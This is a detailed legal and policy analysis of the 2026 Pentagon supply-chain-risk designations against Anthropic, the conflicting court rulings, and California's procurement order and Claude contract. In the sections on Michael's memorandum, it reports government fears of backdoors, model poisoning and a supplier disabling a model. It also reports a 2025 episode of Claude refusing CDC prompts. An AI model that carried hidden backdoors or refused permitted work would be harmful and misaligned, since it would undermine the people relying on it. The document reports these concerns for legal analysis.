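| Company, on airline work | Hegseth's post | None | None |
| Treasury | Presidential directive | None | None |

On June 29, the personnel office was still within the 180-day grace period. It could keep using Claude while it moved to a replacement, but it could not sign a new contract for Claude. The grace period has since ended. The company's Navy team was in the same position, and since September it has had to keep Claude out of its Navy work.

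The company's airline team has the clearest case for using Claude. Only Hegseth's post covered its work, and Lin's injunction blocked that post. The Pentagon's description of the Section 4713 designation also supports the team's case. Its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", which does not restrict their other work. The company would need to keep the two teams' tools separate, and some contractors may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

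The Treasury is allowed to use Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's August order permanently blocks the directive.

The last column depends on two rulings that could still change. If the full D.C. Circuit reheard Anthropic's case and ruled for the company, the designation would no longer restrict the first two users. If a higher court reversed or suspended Lin's order, the other two could face a ban again.

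The commercial effect also went beyond what the designations legally prohibit. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the federal actions, according to evidence the company gave Lin. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that neither designation covered.

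### What the Pentagon removed

Anthropic has no access to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the department and its contractors had to remove Claude themselves. One of those systems was Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform on which the military used Claude to sort and analyze information.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic's products was also less uniform than the removal order suggested. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The agency is part of the Pentagon, where other offices were reportedly removing older Anthropic products.

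The Pentagon's migration of its classified systems off Claude ran past the 180-day limit. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11, more than a week after the limit expired, that the fast-tracked migration was still under way. The Pentagon had depended on Claude most in those systems.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news story that relayed the report, attributed the delay in removing them to the number of systems that contained Claude. Outsiders can do little to check whether the removal was complete. The department had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and military staff were using OpenAI's tools more.

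## The government's reasons and the two court rulings

When Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label on Friday, February 27, the Pentagon had not yet written down why it considered Anthropic a risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed both designations the next day. Judge Lin has since found Michael's reasons baseless, while a D.C. Circuit panel has found them sufficient.

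### Michael's memorandum

Michael's main fear, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted it, was that the military "would be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that if Anthropic thought someone had crossed one of its limits, it might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic might also, in his view, deliver a model with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in). He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

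Most of that could be true of any AI supplier. Michael said Anthropic was different because the risk it posed had grown in stages. At first there was only a business negotiation, and the department could probably manage the risk. The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, by his account, it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further when Anthropic began using the talks for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership questioned how the military was using Claude. By March 2 Michael considered the risk "fully mature".

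The core of the argument is sensible. Nobody can predict a large language model's behavior from its internal numbers, so a buyer learns what the model will do mainly by trying it. Anthropic decides in training what Claude should refuse, and it openly objects to some military uses, so it has a motive to train those objections into the next model. A commander might discover them only when the model refused a task or, worse, did it badly without warning, and by then the contract would be no protection. The government's briefs repeatedly cited the 2025 episode in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on July 30, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

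### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor and then has no access to it, so it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model is static, so it cannot drift on its own. Anthropic also cannot send out patches the way most software makers do. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to agree to replace the old one with it.

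Before agreeing, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new model. They give it prompts that resemble its future work and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would write. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its position changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build something harmful into a future version.

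The poisoning charge is harder to refute. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, so it has the opportunity, and no set of tests can rule out a behavior that appears only in circumstances the testers never try. But the same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon was adopting, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other black-box model. Its case therefore depended on whether Anthropic's conduct in the dispute gave the Pentagon reason to think the company would sabotage its own product.

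### Lin's finding of retaliation

The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin's March 26 injunction had already treated Anthropic's inability to touch a deployed model as decisive and unrebutted. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and it complied with it for five months.

By the July 30 hearing, both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who followed the hearing live for Lawfare. Lin told the government's lawyers that she found their position "really troubling". She also thought the record had "gotten worse for the government", Michigan Public reported. She issued her 59-page order on August 27.

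A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same even without the speech.

The government's first defense was that this was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, citing Supreme Court rulings that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public importance. Amodei's essay, interview and public statement were about how far a government should use powerful AI, a broader issue than one contract. The government did not contest the deterrent effect.

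Lin relied mostly on the government's own words to determine its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Michael's memorandum was worse for the government because it was the formal justification and listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The timing was further evidence, since no agency had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic in several years of working with it until the dispute became public.

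The government replied that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the label even if the company had kept quiet. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and nobody had punished him until Anthropic turned down the contract terms. This is a serious point, and Lin's answer to it is uneven. She reasoned that accepting the terms would not have prevented the label, since the government's lawyers now said they feared sabotage whatever the contract allowed. But the lawyers took that position months later, in litigation. On February 24, Hegseth had told Anthropic it could avoid the label by accepting the terms by Friday.

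Lin also pointed to Michael's March 4 email, in which he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The email badly undermines the claim that Anthropic was a security threat, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to prepare to sign a new contract with a company it suspected of sabotage. It is weaker evidence that speech was the motive, because it fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon used the label as pressure to get the terms it wanted.

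Courts give the government more leeway over the speech of its own employees and contractors, and the government asked Lin to apply that looser test. She held that it did not apply because banning a company from every agency and ordering other firms to boycott it went well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even under the looser test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

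### Lin's findings on notice and the statute

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by publicly branding it a danger and taking away its right to compete for federal work, both without warning. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in a similar dispute. It held that the Pentagon owed Hesai notice and a chance to respond before calling it a "Chinese military company", unless the department could show a specific need for haste. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. She thought notice would have mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Secrecy did not justify the lack of notice either, since the government later filed the entire record on the public docket.

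Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if being stubborn or asking awkward questions made a supplier an adversary, the law would place no limit on the secretary.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires:

- Hegseth wrote that milder measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.
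- He sent Congress six identical letters without the discussion of milder measures that the statute calls for.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. Michael said that a reorganization had given his office this job for AI, but the department had not changed its regulation.

Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and the formal designation followed a day later. The only earlier document supporting it was a vendor's background report of February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and that report contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

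Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had usurped the powers of Congress, because the company had mentioned the relevant laws only in passing. Four defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's board, won on every claim because they had done nothing to carry out the ban. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated the narrower claim that they had issued unauthorized final orders.

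### What Lin ordered

Gellis and Masnick reported in *supply chain risk*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, that Anthropic obtained all the relief it had sought, including a permanent injunction and vacatur, which cancels an agency's decision. The vacatur canceled the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's post. It could not cancel Trump's directive because the President was not a defendant, so the injunction bars the agencies from carrying out the directive.

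The government had asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's. She refused because Anthropic's designation was wrong in substance, whereas the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in Hesai's. She also refused to suspend the injunction for seven days, noting that the government had been under the earlier injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

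Like the March injunction, the relief leaves agencies free to stop buying Claude by lawful means, and it does not affect the Section 4713 designation.

### The case against Lin's ruling

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which Lin had left it free to do. It is a weaker defense of the label, because an unsuitable supplier is not necessarily a saboteur.

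The Pentagon has a better argument about subcontractors. Ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not remove Claude from products that other companies sell to the military, so ordinary purchasing powers might not be enough. Lin fairly answered that Michael had never raised this concern in his memorandum. She also pointed to a regulation that stops contractors from hiring companies the government has suspended or debarred. But the Pentagon would first have to suspend or debar Anthropic, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include ordinary Claude. This milder measure might therefore have missed some of the software the Pentagon wanted to remove.

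On appeal, the government could also cite a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision in a case brought by the American Federation of Government Employees, which upheld an executive order on national security grounds even though hostile remarks about the union had accompanied it. Lin distinguished that case because the remarks appeared in a separate sheet of talking points, while Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the orders themselves. The distinction is sound for the two posts but less clear for the designation letter, whose operative language is dry and legal, although Michael's supporting memorandum complains about Anthropic's publicity.

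### The Washington case: April and May

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts.

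According to Jones Walker, the judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and asked the parties to answer three: whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic, and whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates. Anthropic's strongest evidence in the California case concerned what happens after delivery, but the judges' third question also covered the period before delivery, when Anthropic does control its models.

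The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer's was the only one supporting the government.

Reporters at the May 19 argument came away with opposite impressions. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the panel would probably rule against the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* read the majority correctly, paying more attention to Katsas and Rao, who doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas said the government was still concerned "that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson, the third judge, described Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular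 overreach", a remark that Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also recorded.

### The September 25 ruling

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from Michael's memorandum and held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the 2018 law covers. The risk included Claude's use by contractors. "Ample support" refers to the statute's test, under which the court must set aside a designation that lacks substantial support in the agency's record. That test is easier for the Pentagon to meet than one requiring proof that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

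Katsas also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quoted him. He reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic's claims of retaliation and unfair process therefore failed, as did its reading of the statute. Morse added that the ruling allowed Hegseth to exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds, without first hearing from the company. The panel denied Anthropic's petitions outright, which means it was satisfied that it had jurisdiction.

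Henderson dissented, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The "not" is missing from the Clearinghouse's summary, but without it her argument would be a reason to uphold the designation. If so, she disagreed with Katsas and Rao at least partly about what the definition covers, which fits what she said in May.

### The case against the D.C. Circuit's ruling

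In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and neglected what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. Judges usually start with a law's text, and this text covers harm by "any person", so Congress's statements alone may not persuade them. But the text also gives Anthropic an argument, because the definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data before it reaches "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Those items all involve someone secretly turning a product against its user, which publishing a usage policy does not do.

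The practical objection is that the ruling seems to have no clear limit. Every large language model is unpredictable and hard to inspect. If those traits and an official's distrust are enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company that argued with it. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The majority's supporters can reply that Congress gave the secretary wide discretion, with reports to Congress and yearly reviews as checks.

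The claim of urgency is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Hegseth skipped the usual 30 days for a reply, saying the matter was too urgent, yet the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. Anthropic pointed out this tension in its motion for a stay. The two positions can be compatible, since an agency may need to stop new purchases immediately but take months to replace an old system. Still, there was little reason not to let Anthropic reply during the first 30 of those days, before the decision became final.

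### Why the results differ

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws, and neither can overrule the other.

| | San Francisco (No. 26-cv-01996) | Washington (No. 26-1049) |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Both February 27 posts, the Section 3252 designation and the agencies' compliance | The Section 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
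| Michael's reasons | Implausible and probably a pretext | "Ample support" |
| Acting without advance notice | Unconstitutional, since nothing showed urgency | Lawful on urgent national security grounds |
| Retaliation claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

The rulings differ partly because Lin had to decide whether an American company with a security clearance was an "adversary," and Katsas did not. The scope of the cases also mattered. Lin's case involved a ban covering every federal agency and an order, which the government had stopped defending, that military contractors boycott Anthropic. Both looked like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors may use on Pentagon work, which looks much more like ordinary purchasing.

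The two courts also differed in the evidence they could consider. Lin could look beyond the agency's record when deciding the constitutional claims, and she admitted Michael's March 4 email as evidence of bad faith. A court of appeals reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on the record the agency compiled.

These differences do not fully explain why the two courts disagreed. Both laws refer to sabotage and malicious functions, and both designations rested on the same memorandum. Lin found no articulable reason in it to suspect sabotage, even after giving the military "maximum deference". Katsas and Rao thought it was enough that the technology was opaque and the Pentagon distrusted its supplier. The courts also disagree on the constitutional claims, which do not depend on the wording of either statute. The underlying question is how much evidence judges should demand before accepting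 an official's prediction about national security. Lin's demand for some evidence specific to Anthropic is more convincing, because the government had conceded that the technology did not set the company apart.

### Where the cases stand

In its October 13 petition to the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth unlawfully skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit cases. The D.C. Circuit cases probably include the Hesai decision. The company warns that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to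 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon declined to comment.

Public reports show no decision on the petition by early December. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had delayed the effect of its ruling, but this gave Anthropic no relief because no court had suspended the designation. For the same reason, a vote to rehear the case would not by itself let the Pentagon's contractors go back to Claude. Anthropic would need a stay or a final victory. If the full court declines to rehear the case, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

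In California, Lin's permanent injunction replaced the March one, so the government's original appeal, which both sides had put on hold, is probably moot. To contest the August judgment, the government would have to appeal again within 60 days of the judgment's entry, which put the deadline in late October at the earliest. It is unclear from published accounts whether the government met that deadline. If the Ninth Circuit took up the case and agreed with Lin about retaliation, two federal appeals courts would disagree about the same events, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such disagreements.

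In early December 2026 the Section 4713 designation is therefore the only one of the federal measures against Anthropic still in force.

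## California's order to review federal labels for itself

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026, four days after Judge Lin's injunction. Because Lin had delayed the injunction's effect by a week, both federal designations were still in force that day. The order does not name Anthropic or the Pentagon. Its preamble lists "the potential for mass surveillance" among the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). It also describes public purchasing as one of the strongest tools governments have for influencing companies. The order then instructs state officials in five numbered clauses.

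### The review power in clause 2

Clause 2 gives a task to the state's chief information security officer (CISO), who works at the state's technology department (CDT). When Washington labels a company a supply-chain risk, the CISO must examine the decision, although the clause covers only "new designations". If the CISO finds one "improper", CDT and the Department of General Services (DGS), the state's main purchasing office, must jointly issue guidance so that state departments can "continue" buying from the labeled business without difficulty. The clause also allows the CISO to look at other changes in how Washington buys and to recommend a response.

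The review can only help the labeled company. If the CISO decides that a designation is proper, the order does not require anyone to stop buying from the company. Departments also do not have to wait for the CISO's decision before they sign a contract. Clause 2 therefore mainly reassures purchasing officers who hear that the Pentagon has blacklisted a supplier and wonder whether the state may still use it.

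Newsom left the state CISO to decide what "improper" means, and the choice affects how Anthropic's two designations would be judged. If it means unlawful, the CISO would now find that one court has ruled against the Section 3252 designation and another has upheld the Section 4713 designation. If it means technically unfounded, both designations would probably count as improper, because they rested on the same memorandum and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models. If it means politically motivated, the CISO would have to judge the motives of a federal cabinet secretary.

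It would be more useful for a state buyer to ask whether the federal concern applies to the state's own work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum, feared that Claude might fail during a military operation. A clerk who uses Claude to summarize public comments faces no comparable danger. A designation can therefore be proper for the Pentagon but irrelevant to California, and "improper" is an odd word for such a designation.

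The CISO might also lack the evidence to decide. Section 4713 requires the federal agency to explain its decision to the company and to Congress, but not to the states. In Anthropic's case, the government eventually filed its whole record on a public court docket. If the next designation is based on classified intelligence, the CISO may have to judge it without seeing the reasons.

Clause 2 is the only one of the five without a deadline. It also sets no procedure, so the CISO need not hear from the company, give reasons or publish a conclusion. A company could not use the order to force a review, because a standard paragraph at the end says the order gives no one rights they can enforce against the state in court.

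### Whether clause 2 covers Anthropic

Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, almost four weeks before Newsom signed the order. The order took effect immediately, so "new designations" most naturally means those made from March 30 onward. Newsday read it that way, reporting that California would make its own decision "the next time" the federal government labeled a business.

The order could be read more broadly. "New" could mean recent, as opposed to long-standing federal restrictions on companies such as Huawei, and Anthropic's designation was the recent one people had in mind. The word "continue" also suggests a company the state already buys from. But if Newsom wanted to be sure the order covered Anthropic, he could have written "any designation" or named a start date before March 3.

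Even on the narrow reading, clause 2 could apply to Anthropic later. If a civilian agency made its own determination under Section 4713, that would be a new designation. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would be issuing a new designation if it kept its current one after a yearly review. The CISO's optional power over "other federal procurement changes" might cover the General Services Administration's removal of Anthropic from its catalog, which was not a designation.

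### Certifications for vendors

Under clause 1, DGS and CDT had 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications to the governor. A certification here is a statement in which a company describes its policies and safeguards against misuse of its technology and vouches for them. Newsom listed three subjects it should cover:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
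- models that show harmful bias, or that lack controls to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful detention and surveillance

The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) already requires bidders to tell the state in writing if they plan to supply generative AI or use it themselves. The certifications would add an explanation of how the company prevents misuse. The state would still rely on the company's own account, since clause 1 does not call for the state or an outside auditor to test anything.

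The law firm Wiley noted in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) that the clause is not limited to AI vendors. It applies to "entities seeking to do business with the state", and only the words "as applicable" would exempt companies that don't sell AI from explaining their policies on biased models.

A certification of this kind would help Anthropic, because the surveillance limit that the Pentagon rejected is the sort of written policy a vendor could cite to California. But Clause 1 covers unlawful surveillance, so a vendor that had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term could probably still certify.

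Only recommendations were due on July 28. Newsom would then have to accept them, and departments would have to write them into contracts, within the limits of existing purchasing law. Some commentary overstated what would happen that day. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), the consultant Cat Casey predicted that the standards would "start gating access" to California's market on July 28.

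### Barring companies that courts have ruled against

Clause 3 could have harsher consequences for a vendor. It gave the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees DGS and CDT, the same 120 days to recommend changes to the contractor responsibility rules. Those rules govern whether a company is fit to hold a public contract. The changes are meant to keep the state from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties".

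Under this clause, a vendor can be banned only after a court rules against it. That gives a vendor more protection than Anthropic had from the Pentagon, but it narrows the clause considerably. A company that settles a privacy lawsuit usually avoids a ruling, and few vendors will lose a free speech case because the First Amendment restrains governments rather than private firms. The recommendations would have to specify whether a preliminary ruling counts, what happens if a higher court reverses it, and how long a ban lasts.

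### AI tools for state employees

Clause 4 covers the use of AI and sets six tasks for GovOps and its departments, also due within 120 days. They include more training, a trial website or app that groups government services by life event (such as finding a job), and a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data. Clause 5 calls for guidance on watermarking images and video that the state makes or heavily alters with AI.

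Clause 4a matters most for Claude. It directs the agencies to "facilitate employee access to vetted GenAI tools for general use cases", with privacy and security safeguards. Newsom did not define "vetted". In practice, the department that wants the tool does much of the checking. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* requires departments under the governor to assess the risk of their intended use before ordering.

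If the risk is low, the department keeps the form on file and goes ahead. It must send moderate-risk and high-risk plans to CDT and wait for a review, and it must also consult CDT on high-risk plans. Cities, counties and other state bodies are only encouraged to do their own assessment. The procedure focuses on how employees will use an AI tool, while the federal designations concern its maker.

### How lawyers and commentators read the order

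Most of the published analysis came from law firms advising companies that sell to governments, and these firms generally saw clause 2 as a response to the Pentagon. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) called it an apparent reaction to the Anthropic label, and Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) described the state as a "viable contracting alternative" for a labeled company. Casey wrote that one government uses its purchasing to shut a vendor out while another uses it "to pull that vendor back in".

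Clause 2 is a modest counterweight to federal retaliation. It keeps a market open, but it doesn't commit California to buy anything, and it can't restore the business Anthropic lost with the Pentagon and its contractors. Its main value to a labeled company may be as a signal. A large government's refusal to take the label at face value might have calmed some of Anthropic's worried business customers, but the state would have to announce a conclusion.

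The firms also warned that vendors could face conflicting duties. Morgan Lewis included clause 2 in this warning, but the clause is unlikely to cause conflict because it requires nothing of vendors. For example, a software contractor working for both the Pentagon and California could keep its projects separate, leaving Claude out of Pentagon work as the Pentagon requires and using it on state projects as California would allow.

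The certifications are more likely to cause trouble, because a company may have to make seemingly conflicting promises about the same model. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow what the administration calls "Unbiased AI Principles". In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force models to give false results. Cleary Gottlieb expected companies to struggle to describe their bias controls in a way that satisfied California without attracting federal scrutiny. Cleary Gottlieb and Morgan Lewis also thought California's order might face legal challenges, which Morgan Lewis thought could include a preemption claim.

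The conflict may be manageable. Cleary Gottlieb acknowledged that California's clause concerns a company's safeguards and does not dictate a model's answers. Morgan Lewis pointed out that contractors have had practice with conflicting federal and state requirements since early 2025, when the federal government began prohibiting diversity programs that some states still required in their contracts. Large vendors might also adopt a single policy for all customers. The Government Contractor (2026), a trade publication, expected California's terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally.

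Newsom also had political reasons for the order. His office contrasted it with the Trump administration's approach, which it accused of rolling back protections. Newsday noted that union leaders had said in February that they would not support him for president without stronger protections for workers against AI, while tech industry donors were spending heavily on California politics. The order offered something to both unions and donors, because it restricted AI vendors and also expanded the state's use of AI.

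### What the state has delivered

As far as public records show, California had not published a review of the Anthropic label, or any guidance under clause 2, by early December 2026. The table lists what was public by then on the main tasks.

| Clause | Task | Due | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend vendor certifications | July 28 | None |
| 2 | Review new federal designations | No deadline | None |
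| 3 | Recommend rules for barring contractors | July 28 | None |
| 4a | Give employees vetted AI tools | July 28 | Notice to departments about Poppy, the state's own assistant, June 3; SITeS contracts, June 29 |
| 4e | Expand training | July 28 | A "Gen AI Bootcamp" on CDT's website by late July |
| 4f | Publish a data minimization toolkit | July 28 | An undated toolkit |
| 5 | Issue watermarking guidance | July 28 | None |

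The blanks don't prove that officials missed the deadline. The recommendations under clauses 1 and 3 were for the governor, who had no duty to release them. The watermarking guidance, however, had to reach departments before they could follow it. On August 2, five days after the deadline, the California Department of Technology (2026) generated an index of web pages. It includes notices as minor as a change in website security certificates, but no page with a title about watermarks or federal designations. The index omits documents posted only as PDFs, and the state could have sent guidance to departments privately.

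On September 18, Newsom signed another AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It lists what his administration had produced under his 2023 order on AI, including purchasing guidelines, workforce reports and pilot projects. It mentions the March order only as an instruction he had given and reports no progress on it. The new order focuses on the safety of the most advanced models and does not address the certifications or the review of federal labels.

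The state did better on clause 4, although the March order deserves limited credit. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* closely matches clause 4f and covers vendor contracts, but it does not mention the order. The SITeS contracts, through which departments can buy Claude, were under way before the label existed. The California Department of Technology's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN) Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI* (2025) set a January 20 deadline for proposals, five weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

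When the contracts opened on June 29, the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) attributed them to Executive Order N-30-25, an earlier order on government efficiency. The notice does not mention the March order or any federal designation. California made Claude available to its whole government without publicly using the review power that Newsom had created three months earlier, probably because it did not need to. A statewide contract announced by the governor made it clearer than any guidance could that departments were free to buy from Anthropic.

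## What California bought in June 2026

California's agreement with Anthropic lets departments buy Claude but does not require them to. The state has announced no minimum order or total value.

### The offer

Departments get half-price seats along with free training and technical help from Anthropic's developers, who also advise them on fitting Claude into their work. Cities and counties get the same offer. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom did not specify how much training or developer time a department can expect, so the value of this help is hard to estimate. It could matter more than the discount to a small department with no AI staff.

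Once a department has assessed the risk of its planned use, it orders through SITeS by sending the California Department of Technology (CDT) a standard form. Local governments email the same form. The contracts cover "general office productivity", which CDT defines broadly to include drafting, translation, scheduling and data analysis.

Departments could already get Claude, but less directly. The California Department of Technology (CDT) listed the routes in a July 2025 notice, *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools*. A department could buy AI tools through the state's existing cloud contracts, and the notice mentioned Claude as something Amazon's cloud service might offer. A department could also order from an online marketplace of pre-approved services, or sign its own contract with a vendor or reseller, which meant submitting a risk assessment and getting the vendor to accept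 the state's AI terms. CDT wanted to replace much of this with central contracts that needed "just a purchase order".

The governor's office called Claude "the first AI productivity tool" available to all state agencies. That is true only of SITeS, since the 2025 notice gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude as examples of tools agencies could already buy.

### Price, length and data terms

The announcements from CDT and the governor's office leave out most of the terms a buyer would want to know. Those terms may still be public, because CDT says the contracts are on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website.

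Notices from the bidding stage provide some of the missing details. BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025) and Starbridge (2025), both from companies that track government bids, copy or summarize CDT's invitation to vendors. They show what the state asked for in December 2025, which may differ from what it signed.

| Term | What the state announced in June and July | What the bid notices add |
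|---|---|---|
| Seat price | 50 percent off, with no dollar figure | Nothing |
| Signing date | None; the SITeS contracts took effect on June 29 | Nothing |
| Type of contract | Statewide SITeS contract | Came from Invitation to Negotiate 37485 |
| Length | None | Three years expected, plus two optional one-year extensions |
| Data handling | None specific to Claude | Requirements on security and on where data is stored |
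| Competing bidders | None named | Open to "qualified Proposers" |

Without knowing the seat price, nobody outside the deal can calculate what a department will spend. Suppose, for illustration, that a seat normally costs $30 a month. A department with 1,000 users would pay $360,000 a year at full price and $180,000 with the discount. Whatever the real price, 1,000 discounted seats cost as much as 500 at full price. If the department buys all 1,000 and only 400 people use them, it spends more than it would have on 400 seats at full price.

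It is also unclear which price the 50 percent discount applies to. Software companies often give large customers a discount anyway, so California could be saving well under half of the price it would otherwise have negotiated.

Orange County gave Anthropic a three-year, $72,000 contract without competitive bidding, starting in August 2025, according to Govly's *Claude 3 AI Software Licenses*. That is $24,000 a year, but the listing doesn't give the number of users, so we can't work out the price per user.

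Data terms matter more for a government than for most customers, because employees may paste tax, medical or licensing records into a prompt. State rules offer some protection. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* prohibits changes to the state's standard AI terms without the state's approval, so Anthropic presumably accepted them. The announcements do not cover how long Anthropic may keep what employees type or whether it may train future models on it.

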